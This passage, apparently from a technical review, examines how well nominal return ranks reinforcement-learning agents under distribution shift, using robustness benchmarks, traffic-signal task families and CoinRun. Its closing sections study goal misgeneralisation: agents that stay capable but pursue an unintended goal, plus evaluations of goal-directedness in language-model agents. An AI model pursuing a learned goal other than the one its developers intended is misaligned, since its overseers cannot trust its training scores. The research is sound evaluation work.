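Adding noise to the training rewards raised the clean return by 18% and 10%. Gu and colleagues used only three seeds for single-agent tasks, so the gains could be luck, but they are a reason not to assume that disturbances in training always reduce clean return.

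The suite's results cover too few algorithms to give a useful correlation between nominal and shifted return. Some cover only one algorithm, which leaves nothing to rank, and the rest are curves for at most three at a time. With three algorithms, rho can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

### Twenty algorithms at four levels of shift

The main experiment in RobustRLlib is much larger. Chen and colleagues trained 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms with five seeds each, then ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition. Eight of the algorithms learn *online*, by interacting with the simulator, and twelve learn *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded data. The experiment has 220 perturbation configurations, 110 for each kind.

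Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker account for 144 of the 220. For these bodies, the tester multiplies gravity, a measure of the body's build or the strength of the motors by 0.9 or 1.1 at level 1, and by 0.6 or 1.4 at level 4. The other tasks include a car, a maze and robot arms, and their levels are harder to compare. For one reaching arm, for example, motors at a tenth of normal strength are level 3 and motors at double strength are level 4.

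To average over tasks, Chen and colleagues convert returns to

score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the return and the other two values are fixed for each task. For the Hopper they are −20, from a random policy, and 3,234, from an expert, so a return of 2,000 scores 62.

The robust algorithms lead the standard ones by 10.3 points at level 1 and by 5.1 at level 4, and both groups score lower as the shift grows. Part of this lead has nothing to do with robust training. Many of the robust algorithms extend a standard one, and some of those base algorithms are stronger than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare each method with its own base where it has one:

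| Family of robust algorithms | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, varied training environments | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The 95% intervals for the last two values in the right-hand column include zero. Even the online gains may overstate the benefit of robust training, because two of the three methods behind the 5.5 were trained for about 5 million steps, as in their original release, while their base algorithm was trained for 2 million.

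Level 1 is also newer to some agents than to others. DR-SAC, a version of the algorithm SAC, trains with *domain randomisation*, which draws new physical settings for each episode. For the three walking and running bodies, it draws gravity, build and motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal, so every level-1 setting is at the edge of DR-SAC's training range but OOD for plain SAC.

These results don't show whether nominal return ranks the algorithms correctly, because a gap between group averages is compatible with any order within the groups. Chen and colleagues publish individual algorithms' scores only as charts, so readers cannot calculate rho at each shift level. Even with the raw scores, estimates of rho would be imprecise. Online and offline algorithms face different tasks and need separate rankings, which leaves eight algorithms in the online ranking and twelve in the offline one.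 A rho of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.93 for the online algorithms and −0.02 to 0.89 for the offline ones.

A smaller experiment on the Hopper gives some indirect evidence. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies its observations, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Whichever method ranked first under nominal conditions was therefore not the best under at least two of these four shifts, though the nominal ranking may still have ordered the other methods well.

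Return under shift can leave out information a buyer needs. In a drawer-opening task with altered physics, SPiDR-PPO and DR-PPO both scored 99.6% for performance, so no correlation between returns could distinguish them. But SPiDR-PPO stayed within its joint-strain limit in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

### Sorting the losses by what shifted

Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results, grouping them by which part of the interaction had changed. Besides the noise experiments, they used RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that learn from camera images. They do not report rho, but their tables give a training score and shifted scores for six or seven methods per task. The rho values below were calculated from those tables for this report, using average ranks for ties.

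| Task and change | Part that changed | Methods | Rho, from mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, camera moved | Observations | 6 | 0.59, 0.78 |
| Robot hand, new colours | Starting state | 6 | −0.20, −0.38 |
| Robot arm, replaced by other arms | Dynamics and starting state | 7 | −0.47 |
| Legged robot, new colours and lighting | Dynamics and starting state | 7 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Driving, new weather and lighting | Starting state | 7 | 0.89, 0.57, 0.25 |
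| Driving, new road layouts | Starting state | 7 | −0.14 |

With seven methods, a rho of zero has an interval from −0.75 to 0.75, so no single row is strong evidence. Several of the training scores, again read off graphs, are nearly tied.

The robot hand is the most instructive case because the same six trained methods were tested under both changes. Their training ranking is a fair guide to performance under the camera change but no guide under the colour change. VRL3 and CURL are near the top in training, with success rates of 90% and 86%. Both still succeed 61% of the time after a mild camera change, but they fall to 0% and 0.5% after a mild colour change.

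In the driving task, rho falls steadily as the weather gets worse. DrQ, which has the lowest training return, comes last in the mildest conditions and second in the harshest. Severity can therefore affect rho within one kind of change, even though it did not explain the differences between kinds in LIBERO-Pro2.0.

Only the row with replaced arms involves a clear change in the robot's physics, and the new arms also look different. All seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their return, ending with returns between 76 and 103. Differences that small could easily come from the choice of episodes, so the rank correlation of −0.47 is poor evidence that methods that do better in training do worse with a new body.

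The reanalysis compares methods mainly by the percentage of return they lose, which can mislead in the same way as the generalisation gap. In the harshest weather, DrQ loses 40% of its return and another method, SRM, loses 51%, but SRM's return is still higher, at 45 compared with 23 for DrQ.

### ARCUS-H: return against a stability score

The preprint *ARCUS-H* (2026) correlates ordinary return with behaviour under stress across many agents. Its software stresses trained policies and gives each a *stability score* that combines five measures called competence, coherence, continuity, integrity and meaning. The full results, posted later, cover 979,200 episodes, 51 algorithm-environment pairs and eight kinds of stress, including sensor noise and motor failure.

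The Pearson correlation between normalised return and stability is 0.24, so return explains 5.7% of the variance in stability (r² = 0.057). A heading in the posted summary lists 3.7%, which would require a correlation of 0.19. The text under the heading lists 94.3% as unexplained, which matches 5.7%.

The stability score is a composite, so 0.24 is not the correlation between J_ID and J_OOD. An agent might keep most of its return under stress but move quite differently, and a measure of coherence or continuity could then lower its score. The score may matter to someone who wants predictable movement, but finding the agent with the highest return under a noisy sensor requires the return itself.

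The correlation is also less certain than its published 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.35 suggests. That interval is close to what the Fisher formula gives for 255 independent observations, but the data consist of five observations from each of only 51 algorithm-environment pairs. If observations within a pair are closely related, the effective number may be nearer 51, and the interval widens to about −0.04 to 0.48.

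The observations are pooled from 12 environments, and stability differs greatly between them. With the same type of network, agents under sensor noise *collapsed* (fell below a stability threshold) 13% of the time in the video game Space Invaders and 42% in Pong. If half the variance in stability lay between environments and none of the variance in normalised return did, pooling would reduce a within-environment correlation of 0.34 to 0.24.

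*ARCUS-H* also reports that 87% of policies change rank between the two scores, and that the average move is 74.4 places. The average is more useful than the percentage, which counts even a one-place move. Two unrelated rankings of 255 items would differ by 85 places on average, so the two rankings agree only slightly more than expected by chance, consistent with the correlation of 0.24.

The first version of the preprint, from March 2026, reports a correlation of 0.14 between return and collapse rate under "valence inversion", a stress that reverses the reward. Higher return went with slightly more collapse, the opposite of the later result. The p-value of 0.364 implies about 45 agents and a confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42. The preprint treats this as confirmation that return does not capture fragility, but the interval includes moderate correlations.

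That test has a more basic problem. If the policies are frozen, reversing the reward cannot change their actions, so any collapse would have to occur because the score includes the reward. The scores of the agents with the highest returns would then fall the most when the sign flips, which could produce a positive correlation between return and collapse even if every agent behaved as before.

The comparison of two algorithms under sensor noise avoids this problem. SAC collapsed 92.5% of the time and TD3 61.0%. An earlier run gave almost the same rates. *ARCUS-H* attributes the difference to SAC's *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping its actions varied. This is a conjecture, and Zouitine and colleagues cite work that credits the same bonus with making SAC more robust. Training SAC with bonuses of different sizes and comparing the collapse rates would test the conjecture directly.

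### When training for robustness costs nominal return

The mix of training methods in a population can change rho even if nothing else does. Suppose three walkers train in the ordinary way and three train under varied physics. The second group learns a more cautious gait, which is slower on the standard body and holds up better on a heavier one. These returns are invented:

| Walker | Nominal return | Return with heavier body |
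|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 900 | 400 |
| Ordinary 2 | 880 | 370 |
| Ordinary 3 | 850 | 330 |
| Robust 1 | 810 | 640 |
| Robust 2 | 790 | 610 |
| Robust 3 | 760 | 570 |

Within each group the order is the same in both columns, so rho is 1. Across all six, every walker's rank changes by three places, the squared rank differences add up to 54, and rho is 1 − 324/210 = −0.54. A lab that picked by nominal return would choose Ordinary 1 and give up 240 points with the heavier body. Testing the top three by nominal return would not help, because all three are ordinary walkers.

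With the heavier-body returns held fixed, the sign of rho depends on how much robust training changes nominal return. Here it lowers each walker's nominal return by 90 points. If it lowered it by only 5, the two groups would alternate in the nominal ranking and rho would be 0.20. If it raised nominal return by 60, the robust walkers would lead in both columns and rho would be 1.

The weight penalty in the cube-pushing study was a real case of this trade-off. Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on walking robots, training each with ten seeds and testing it on a grid of friction and mass settings. Plain TD3 trained only on the standard body, while RARL, which builds on TD3, trained against an adversary that disturbs the robot. The table gives each method's average return over the grid and its return in the worst setting.

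| Body | Average, TD3 | Average, RARL | Worst case, TD3 | Worst case, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 2,600 | 4,651 | −124 | 960 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 | 207 | −546 | −212 |
| Hopper | 733 | 276 | 69 | 170 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,533 | 104,765 | 64,577 | 67,822 |
| Walker | 2,965 | 2,493 | 114 | 360 |

RARL has a higher worst-case return for every body, though the difference for the humanoid is far smaller than the variation between seeds. Its average return is lower for three bodies. For the HalfCheetah, the average is more than 2,100 points lower, while the worst case is only 334 points higher and still negative.

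M2TD3, which trains against the most harmful physical settings it can find, beats TD3 on both average and worst-case return in the shifted tests for all five bodies. Domain randomisation has the highest average for all five, while M2TD3 has the best worst case for all but the HalfCheetah, so which method ranks first often depends on the measure used. The rank correlation (rho) between average and worst-case return across the five methods, newly calculated from the published returns, is between 0.6 and 0.8 for each body.

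Zouitine and colleagues do not list returns on the standard body separately, so we cannot tell from their results whether nominal return would have ranked the methods correctly. In RobustRLlib, the robust group led by 10.3 points at level 1, which suggests that robust training need not lower returns near the standard settings. When the robust group also leads near those settings, the difference between the groups would tend to raise rho.

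A tester with both ordinary and robust agents can calculate rho separately for each group and report the difference between the groups' average returns. All the agents also need the same ID test, usually the standard body. If each walker's ID score came from its own training settings, a domain-randomised walker would face varied physics in both tests, while an ordinary one would face them only in the shifted test. Part of the change in ranking would then come from the difference between the walkers' ID tests.

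## One task setting or a family of them: how rankings of methods change

The standard ID test for walking robots uses one body mass, one limb length and one strength of gravity. The benchmark's designer could have chosen others, but readers treat the scores as evidence about walking in general. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked whether methods rank the same on one such setting as on the whole range it is taken to represent. They trained a new policy for every setting, so they ranked learning methods rather than finished policies.

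RL theory describes a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and starting conditions. Jayawardana and colleagues call one fully specified task a *point MDP* and the collection of tasks it represents a *family*. A traffic-signal benchmark might use a single intersection, while the real problem covers every signalled intersection in a city. They call this mismatch *task underspecification*. The benchmark leaves open which task the method has to solve. This differs from the classifiers discussed earlier, where training left open which solution a model would learn.

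A method's overall score is a weighted average over the family,

overall score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_M s_M

where s_i is the method's score after training on setting i, p_i is the weight of that setting, and M is the number of settings.

### A few settings of simple tasks

The first experiment tested three algorithms (PPO, TD3 and TRPO, a close relative of PPO) on three tasks with five settings each. In one task, a simulated quadcopter must fly through an obstacle course. PPO and TRPO did equally well on the easiest course, but on another PPO led by about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. On two of the five courses, PPO's training got stuck on a policy that kept crashing into the same obstacle.

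Tuning the task itself to one setting may be part of the cause. The usual reward for swinging up a pendulum penalizes large torques. A heavier pendulum needs more torque, so a penalty that suits the standard pendulum could keep a method from learning to swing up the heavier one. Jayawardana and colleagues also found that simplified settings, which researchers often choose for convenience, generally gave better scores than other settings.

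### Traffic signals in Salt Lake City

The main case study compares six traffic-signal controllers, four of which learn. IDQN and IPPO use different learning algorithms, MPLight learns from the difference between incoming and outgoing queues, and MPLight* adds more sensor information. Of the two traditional controllers, max pressure gives green to the movements with the greatest difference between queues, and the fixed-time controller repeats a tuned cycle.

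The family has 164 kinds of intersection, which represent 345 real ones in Salt Lake City. They differ in number of lanes, speed limit, lane length, traffic volume and turning lanes, and each kind has a weight based on how often it occurs. The score is the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed-time controller, so lower is better. For the single setting, Jayawardana and colleagues reran the controllers on one intersection from the German city of Ingolstadt. Jayawardana and colleagues give both rankings in their conference slides:

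| Controller | Learns | Rank, one intersection | Rank, family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pressure | No | 1 | 2 |
| IDQN | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| MPLight | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| IPPO | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| Fixed time, tuned | No | 5 | 1 |
| MPLight* | Yes | 6 | 5 |

Calculated for this report from these ranks, Spearman's rho is 0.31 and Kendall's tau is 0.33. With six controllers, the 95% interval for rho runs from about −0.68 to 0.90, regardless of how many intersections the family has.

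The sum of squared rank differences is 24, and the fixed-time controller accounts for 16 of that. Without the controller, rho is 0.90, and among the four learning methods it is 0.80. The single intersection was therefore a fair guide to choosing among RL methods, but a poor guide to whether to use RL at all. IPPO, for example, scored 0.84 on the single intersection, better than the untuned baseline, but 1.7 over the family, much worse than the baseline.

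This comparison calls for caution because the single intersection is in a different city from the family, so the results also include any difference between German and American intersections. Tuning may also affect the ranking. The fixed-time controller takes little computation to tune, while Jayawardana and colleagues leave hyperparameter tuning out of their computing budget. If the learning methods kept the same hyperparameters everywhere, some of their deficit could come from settings that did not suit each intersection. Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence against RL for traffic signals.

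### Three standard control tasks

The researchers repeated the comparison on three common benchmark tasks, with four methods each. They built each family from every combination of a few physical values, such as masses, lengths and gravity, and weighted all settings equally. The rho values are again newly calculated.

| Task | Settings | Order on the standard setting | Order over the family | Rho |
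|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 576 | All four tied at the maximum | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS | Undefined |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first | At most 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO | 0.8 |

On cart-pole, every method reaches the maximum score in the standard setting, so that setting gives no ranking. Across the family of settings, PPO solved 61% optimally and TRPO 56%. For the pendulum, the text gives only the leading methods, but with four methods and no ties, rho can be at most 0.8 if the leader changes. On HalfCheetah, only the bottom two methods swap places.

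A suite of several tasks does not necessarily solve the problem, since it usually contains only one setting of each. Jayawardana and colleagues ranked four methods on the pendulum, HalfCheetah and a task in which a car has to climb a hill, using every possible combination of one setting per task (180 × 120 × 120, or about 2.6 million). SAC came first in 43% of the combinations, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%.

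The standard settings rank the methods in the order SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3. A new calculation from the published percentages gives an average rho of only 0.35 between this order and the order from a randomly chosen combination of settings, so the standard settings were a weak guide to any particular combination. But the methods' average places are 1.96, 2.41, 2.57 and 3.07, in the same order, so the standard settings did give the typical ranking in this case.

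### Ranking methods and ranking frozen policies

Most of the earlier tests of robustness ran a frozen policy in changed conditions. If π(m, i) is the policy that method m learns in setting i, and setting 0 is the standard one, the two kinds of test score different things:

- frozen policy: the return of π(m, 0) in setting i
- retrained method: the return of π(m, i) in setting i

A frozen policy does well in a new setting if what it learned in the standard setting still works there, whereas a retrained method only has to be able to learn the new setting, even if its old policy would have failed. A city that trains a separate controller for each intersection therefore needs the ranking of retrained methods, while a city that installs one trained controller everywhere needs the ranking of frozen policies.

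Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, provide data on training in one task setting and in a family of them. They trained IDQN, MPLight and FMA2C (in which regional managers set goals for individual intersections) in normal traffic and again in traffic with random incidents that block lanes. They then tested both versions of each method with incidents. The table gives rho between the methods' travel-time rankings in normal traffic and under incidents, calculated for this report, for four of the five road networks. It omits the fifth because the published normal-traffic results for that network repeat those of another.

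| Network | Rho, frozen policies | Rho, retrained methods |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cologne corridor | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cologne region | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 0.5 | 1 |

In the Cologne corridor, FMA2C had the longest travel time of the three methods in normal traffic, at 171 seconds. Its frozen policy also came last under incidents, at 248 seconds, but when FMA2C was trained with incidents, it came first, at 198 seconds. The same kind of training increased IDQN's travel time from 215 seconds to 260.

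With three methods, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers rho from 1 to 0.5, and many of the gaps between methods are small. Each average covers 100 test episodes, and the published spreads for the corridor range from 137 to 223 seconds. If these are standard deviations between episodes, the standard errors of the averages are 14 to 22 seconds, far more than the 3-second difference between the frozen IDQN and MPLight policies. Each method is also represented by a single selected policy. The table shows that the two correlations can differ, but not which is usually higher.

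When methods are retrained, their tuning becomes part of the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best learning rate for IDQN was 0.00001 on two networks and 0.001, a hundred times higher, on the others. A tester who used one rate everywhere would rank the methods partly by how well that rate suited them.

A third possibility is to train one generalist policy on many tasks. *Jaxolotl* (2026) notes that such a policy's scores on different tasks are correlated, so the benchmark treats each independently trained policy as one statistical unit. A generalist tested on 164 intersections therefore counts as one unit, whereas the Salt Lake City study needed a separate policy for each intersection.

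### Choosing settings on a limited budget

Training every method on every setting is expensive. Jayawardana and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the overall score from fewer:

1. Draw settings at random according to their weights, allowing repeats, and average the scores.
2. Draw settings without repeats, then weight each score by the setting's share of the total weight drawn.
3. Group similar settings with *k-means clustering*, which looks for groups whose members are close to the group's mean. Train on the real setting nearest to each mean and give it the weight of the whole group.

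The recommended method is clustering, which generally gave closer estimates with less variation. For traffic signals, it was reasonably accurate once the training budget covered half of the task settings in the family, which still means training 82 policies per method, before any tuning or repeated seeds.

Sampling without repeats overstated a method's performance when the settings it failed on had low weights, and understated it when those settings had high weights. This is probably because common settings count twice, since they are more likely to be drawn and also get more weight in the average.

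Here is an invented city with six kinds of intersection and two methods. Delays are relative to a baseline, and lower is better.

| Kind | Vehicles per hour | Share of intersections | Delay, method A | Delay, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 250 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 300 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 800 | 10% | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 900 | 30% | 1.30 | 1.00 |
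| 6 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.50 | 1.05 |

Over the whole family, A scores 1.04 and B scores 0.96, so B is better. Suppose the tester can afford only two kinds per method. Clustering by traffic volume gives a quiet group with a mean of 250 and a busy group with a mean of 900. Kinds 2 and 5 match these means, and each group contains half of the city's intersections. The estimates are

A: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1.30 = 1.025

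B: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.95

Both are close to the true values and in the right order. If the tester drew two intersections at random with repeats allowed, both would be quiet one time in four, and the tester would then prefer A. A benchmark that used only kind 2 would always rank A higher.

Real intersections have several features, which the tester has to put on comparable scales before clustering. In the Salt Lake City data, the standard deviation is 774 for vehicle inflow and 1.37 for lane count, so without rescaling, inflow would dominate the clustering. Jayawardana and colleagues note that clustering becomes less reliable with many features and suggest drawing settings at random, with repeats, instead. Settings with similar features can also produce different results, because training can fail abruptly, as it did on some of the quadcopter courses. They therefore recommend publishing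 the distribution of scores over the settings, called a *performance profile*, along with the average.

### Who chooses the family and its weights?

An obvious objection is that the evaluator could choose the family and the weights to favour a method. Jayawardana and colleagues' own experiment supports this objection. They generated five random sets of weights for the cart-pole family, and PPO came first under one and last under another. The weights must have been very uneven, because the differences between independent weights of similar size would nearly average out over 576 settings. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can change greatly, but it doesn't measure how much the ranking would change between reasonable choices.

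Testing on a single setting still involves a choice of weights, because it gives that setting all of the weight and every other setting none, usually without a stated reason. With a family, the evaluator has to publish the weights, and readers can replace them. In the invented city, A is better whenever busy intersections make up less than a third of the total, so a quiet town can use the same results and reach the opposite conclusion. Jayawardana and colleagues similarly expect traffic engineers in New York and Salt Lake City to use different weights.

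This reply works best when the family comes from a real population, as with the city's intersections. The cart-pole family is harder to defend because it includes gravity at about a hundredth of the Earth's, and few users have a reason to give that setting any weight.

*SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of alignment benchmarks for language models, offers a way to limit the evaluator's freedom. It admits a test configuration only if every choice in it has a documented source, such as a benchmark's default. For each pair of models, it then reports the share of configurations in which the verdict differs from the majority verdict. This share ranges from 0, when the same model always wins, to 0.5. For methods A and B it would be 0.5, since each wins on three of the six kinds, and that would be a reason not to rely on any single kind.

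### Use of families since the 2022 study

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) urges researchers to state exactly which MDP a benchmark implements, because even one Atari game can be several tasks. For example, two common software libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life and two others do not, which can greatly affect the score. Castro also shows that the ranking of two algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, can change depending on which subset of games is used.

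*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It tuned ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, training about 200 policies for most combinations of algorithm and dataset and using nearly a million GPU-hours. Subsets of its 114 datasets as large as established benchmarks gave conflicting rankings. Tuning also changed the rankings. On 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ once both were tuned. The datasets cover many tasks, so they test the choice of benchmark more broadly than a family of settings for one task would.

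In traffic research, the lab behind the 2022 study released *IntersectionZoo* (2024), a benchmark with one million scenarios in which RL controls vehicles to reduce emissions. It tests whether policies generalise across scenarios rather than whether a method can learn each one separately. Other test sets are much smaller. *Unicorn* (2025) compares methods on eight road networks. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) uses 11 patterns of traffic demand for training and adds an unseen one for testing.

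*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) varies demand at a single intersection. A policy trained on one demand pattern did well on similar patterns and worse on very different ones. One of the recurring gaps that *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) lists in the field is too little testing across times of day, weekdays and weekends, and levels of demand.

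## CoinRun: high training return with the wrong goal

A benchmark with many settings can still miss a weakness if all the settings have the same flaw. CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is at the far right of every level, so an agent can succeed without learning anything about coins.

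In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what agents learn from such levels. They first reported the experiment in 2021. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. They then moved the coin to a random accessible place and ran the agents without further training.

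The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level. They often collected it only because it was in their way. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour with ten random seeds. They call it *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal" here is a behavioural term for the outcome an agent reliably brings about when several are possible.

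These accidental coins raise the agent's OOD return well above zero. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. A tester who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent was looking for coins and often failing.

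### Why training return cannot reveal the goal

Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the end. On every training level the two pay out at the same moment, so for any policy π

J_ID(π; R) = J_ID(π; R′)

An agent that seeks the coin therefore has the same true ID return as an equally skilled agent that runs to the end of the level. Any difference between their measured ranks is noise, as in a ceiling effect.

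Six hypothetical agents, three "seekers" and three "runners", each complete 95% of training levels, so each has a true ID return of 9.5. The tester scores each agent over 200 episodes, with a standard error of about 0.15, then repeats the ID test with 200 new episodes.

| Agent | J_ID, first test | J_ID, second test | J_OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker 1 | 9.55 | 9.60 | 9.45 |
| Seeker 2 | 9.40 | 9.65 | 9.30 |
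| Seeker 3 | 9.30 | 9.45 | 9.55 |
| Runner 1 | 9.70 | 9.50 | 5.85 |
| Runner 2 | 9.60 | 9.35 | 5.20 |
| Runner 3 | 9.45 | 9.40 | 5.50 |

Rho between ID and OOD return is −0.60 with the first test and 0.60 with the second, although the agents and their OOD returns are the same in both. With six agents, a random ID order gives a rho at least this far from zero about one time in four. A buyer who relied on the first test would pick Runner 1, whose OOD return is 3.70 points below the best agent's, and running more ID episodes would not prevent this mistake.

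A population of only runners is more misleading. Suppose three half-trained runners reach the end of 60%, 75% and 90% of levels, and collect the moved coin in 36%, 45% and 54%. Rho is 1 because a better runner gets further and passes more coins. The benchmark ranks the agents correctly by running skill, but none of them has learned to seek the coin. This case is realistic, since all ten seeds in the original experiment behaved alike.

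### Loss of skill and a changed goal

An agent can also miss coins because the shift has damaged its skills. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a change in image contrast that corrupts what the agent sees. Suppose a runner faces moved coins and a seeker faces moved coins with the contrast changed as well:

| Agent | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
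|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, normal picture | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Seeker, changed contrast | 55% | 2% | 43% |

The seeker and the runner both have a return of 5.5, so no correlation based on returns can distinguish them. They need different remedies, however. Training with varied contrast would probably help the seeker, but would leave the runner just as likely to run past the coin.

Better skills can worsen the problem of pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. A more accurate model makes incompetent behaviour less likely, but if the policy's estimate of reward is biased, the policy will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

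*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned by accompanying an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that chose a bad order, the agent followed it despite receiving negative rewards. The agent did far worse than a random policy, according to the *Goal Misgeneralization* website. An agent that had lost its skills would probably have done about as well as a random policy.

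### Measuring skill and goal separately

The simplest extra measurement is to record how each episode ends, as in the table above. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck on the training levels, and agents that reached the end without the coin on the test levels. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, because an agent that only runs to the end still collects some coins by chance. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

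Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured skill and goal separately in a simple maze. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. They measured skill by average episode length, which was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured the goal by the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted a share of 80% as a full preference.

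They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Most kept their skill and strongly preferred the yellow gem, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. This is probably because a yellow pixel combines red and green signals, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line in training through either. This is another case of underspecification, but here the seed changes what the agent pursues without reducing its skill.

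Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, a sample of ten seeds would miss such an agent 98% of the time.

The OOD ranking in the two-object test also depends on which goal the tester chooses to reward. If every episode ends at one of the two objects, an agent's success rate for lines is 1 minus its success rate for gems. Rewarding gems instead of lines would therefore reverse the OOD ranking and change the sign of rho, even though the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

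In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) extended this kind of test to 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects. They ran 100 episodes per pair, recording which object, if either, the agent reached first within 200 steps. For each agent, they gave every object a score similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit them, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent.

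Most of these agents had trained on one goal object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours or shapes that the second goal lacked. An agent's return on its latest task therefore doesn't reflect all the preferences that will guide it in a new maze.

Studies of language-model agents also struggle to separate skill from goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests capability first, because consistent failure may reflect limited ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what its measured capabilities would allow. A score of 1 means the agent uses them fully, and 0 means it performs at random. A low score would show that the agent was not fully pursuing the assigned task, but it would take a further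 test to find out what the agent was pursuing instead.

### Finding out which goal the agent learned

"Run to the end" is only a guess about the agents' goal. They might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

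PPO also trains a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In the permeable-wall test, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy continued past it. A tester inferring the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

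The researchers also give a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. It compares the probability of an agent's path under a mixture of goal-directed policies, p_agt, with its probability under a mixture of policies without goals, p_dev. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. In a small grid world, a simulated policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Another policy, which had memorised a single route and otherwise wandered, had a probability of 0.07.

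The method is hard to use in larger environments because the tester has to specify which goals are plausible and the computation quickly becomes intractable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward. This matters for CoinRun because a runner still collects more than half of the coins.

An agent's uncertainty is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask an expert for the next move when it was uncertain. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its actions, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual observations. The agent's internal state appeared not to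 represent the coin, which would explain why a misplaced coin did not prompt it to ask.

### Levels that separate the coin from the end

A benchmark designer can put the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with random coin positions in up to 20% of levels. Randomising the position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further. According to the *Goal Misgeneralization* website, an agent trained with the coin always somewhere in the right-hand 20% of the level also learned to get it wherever it was.

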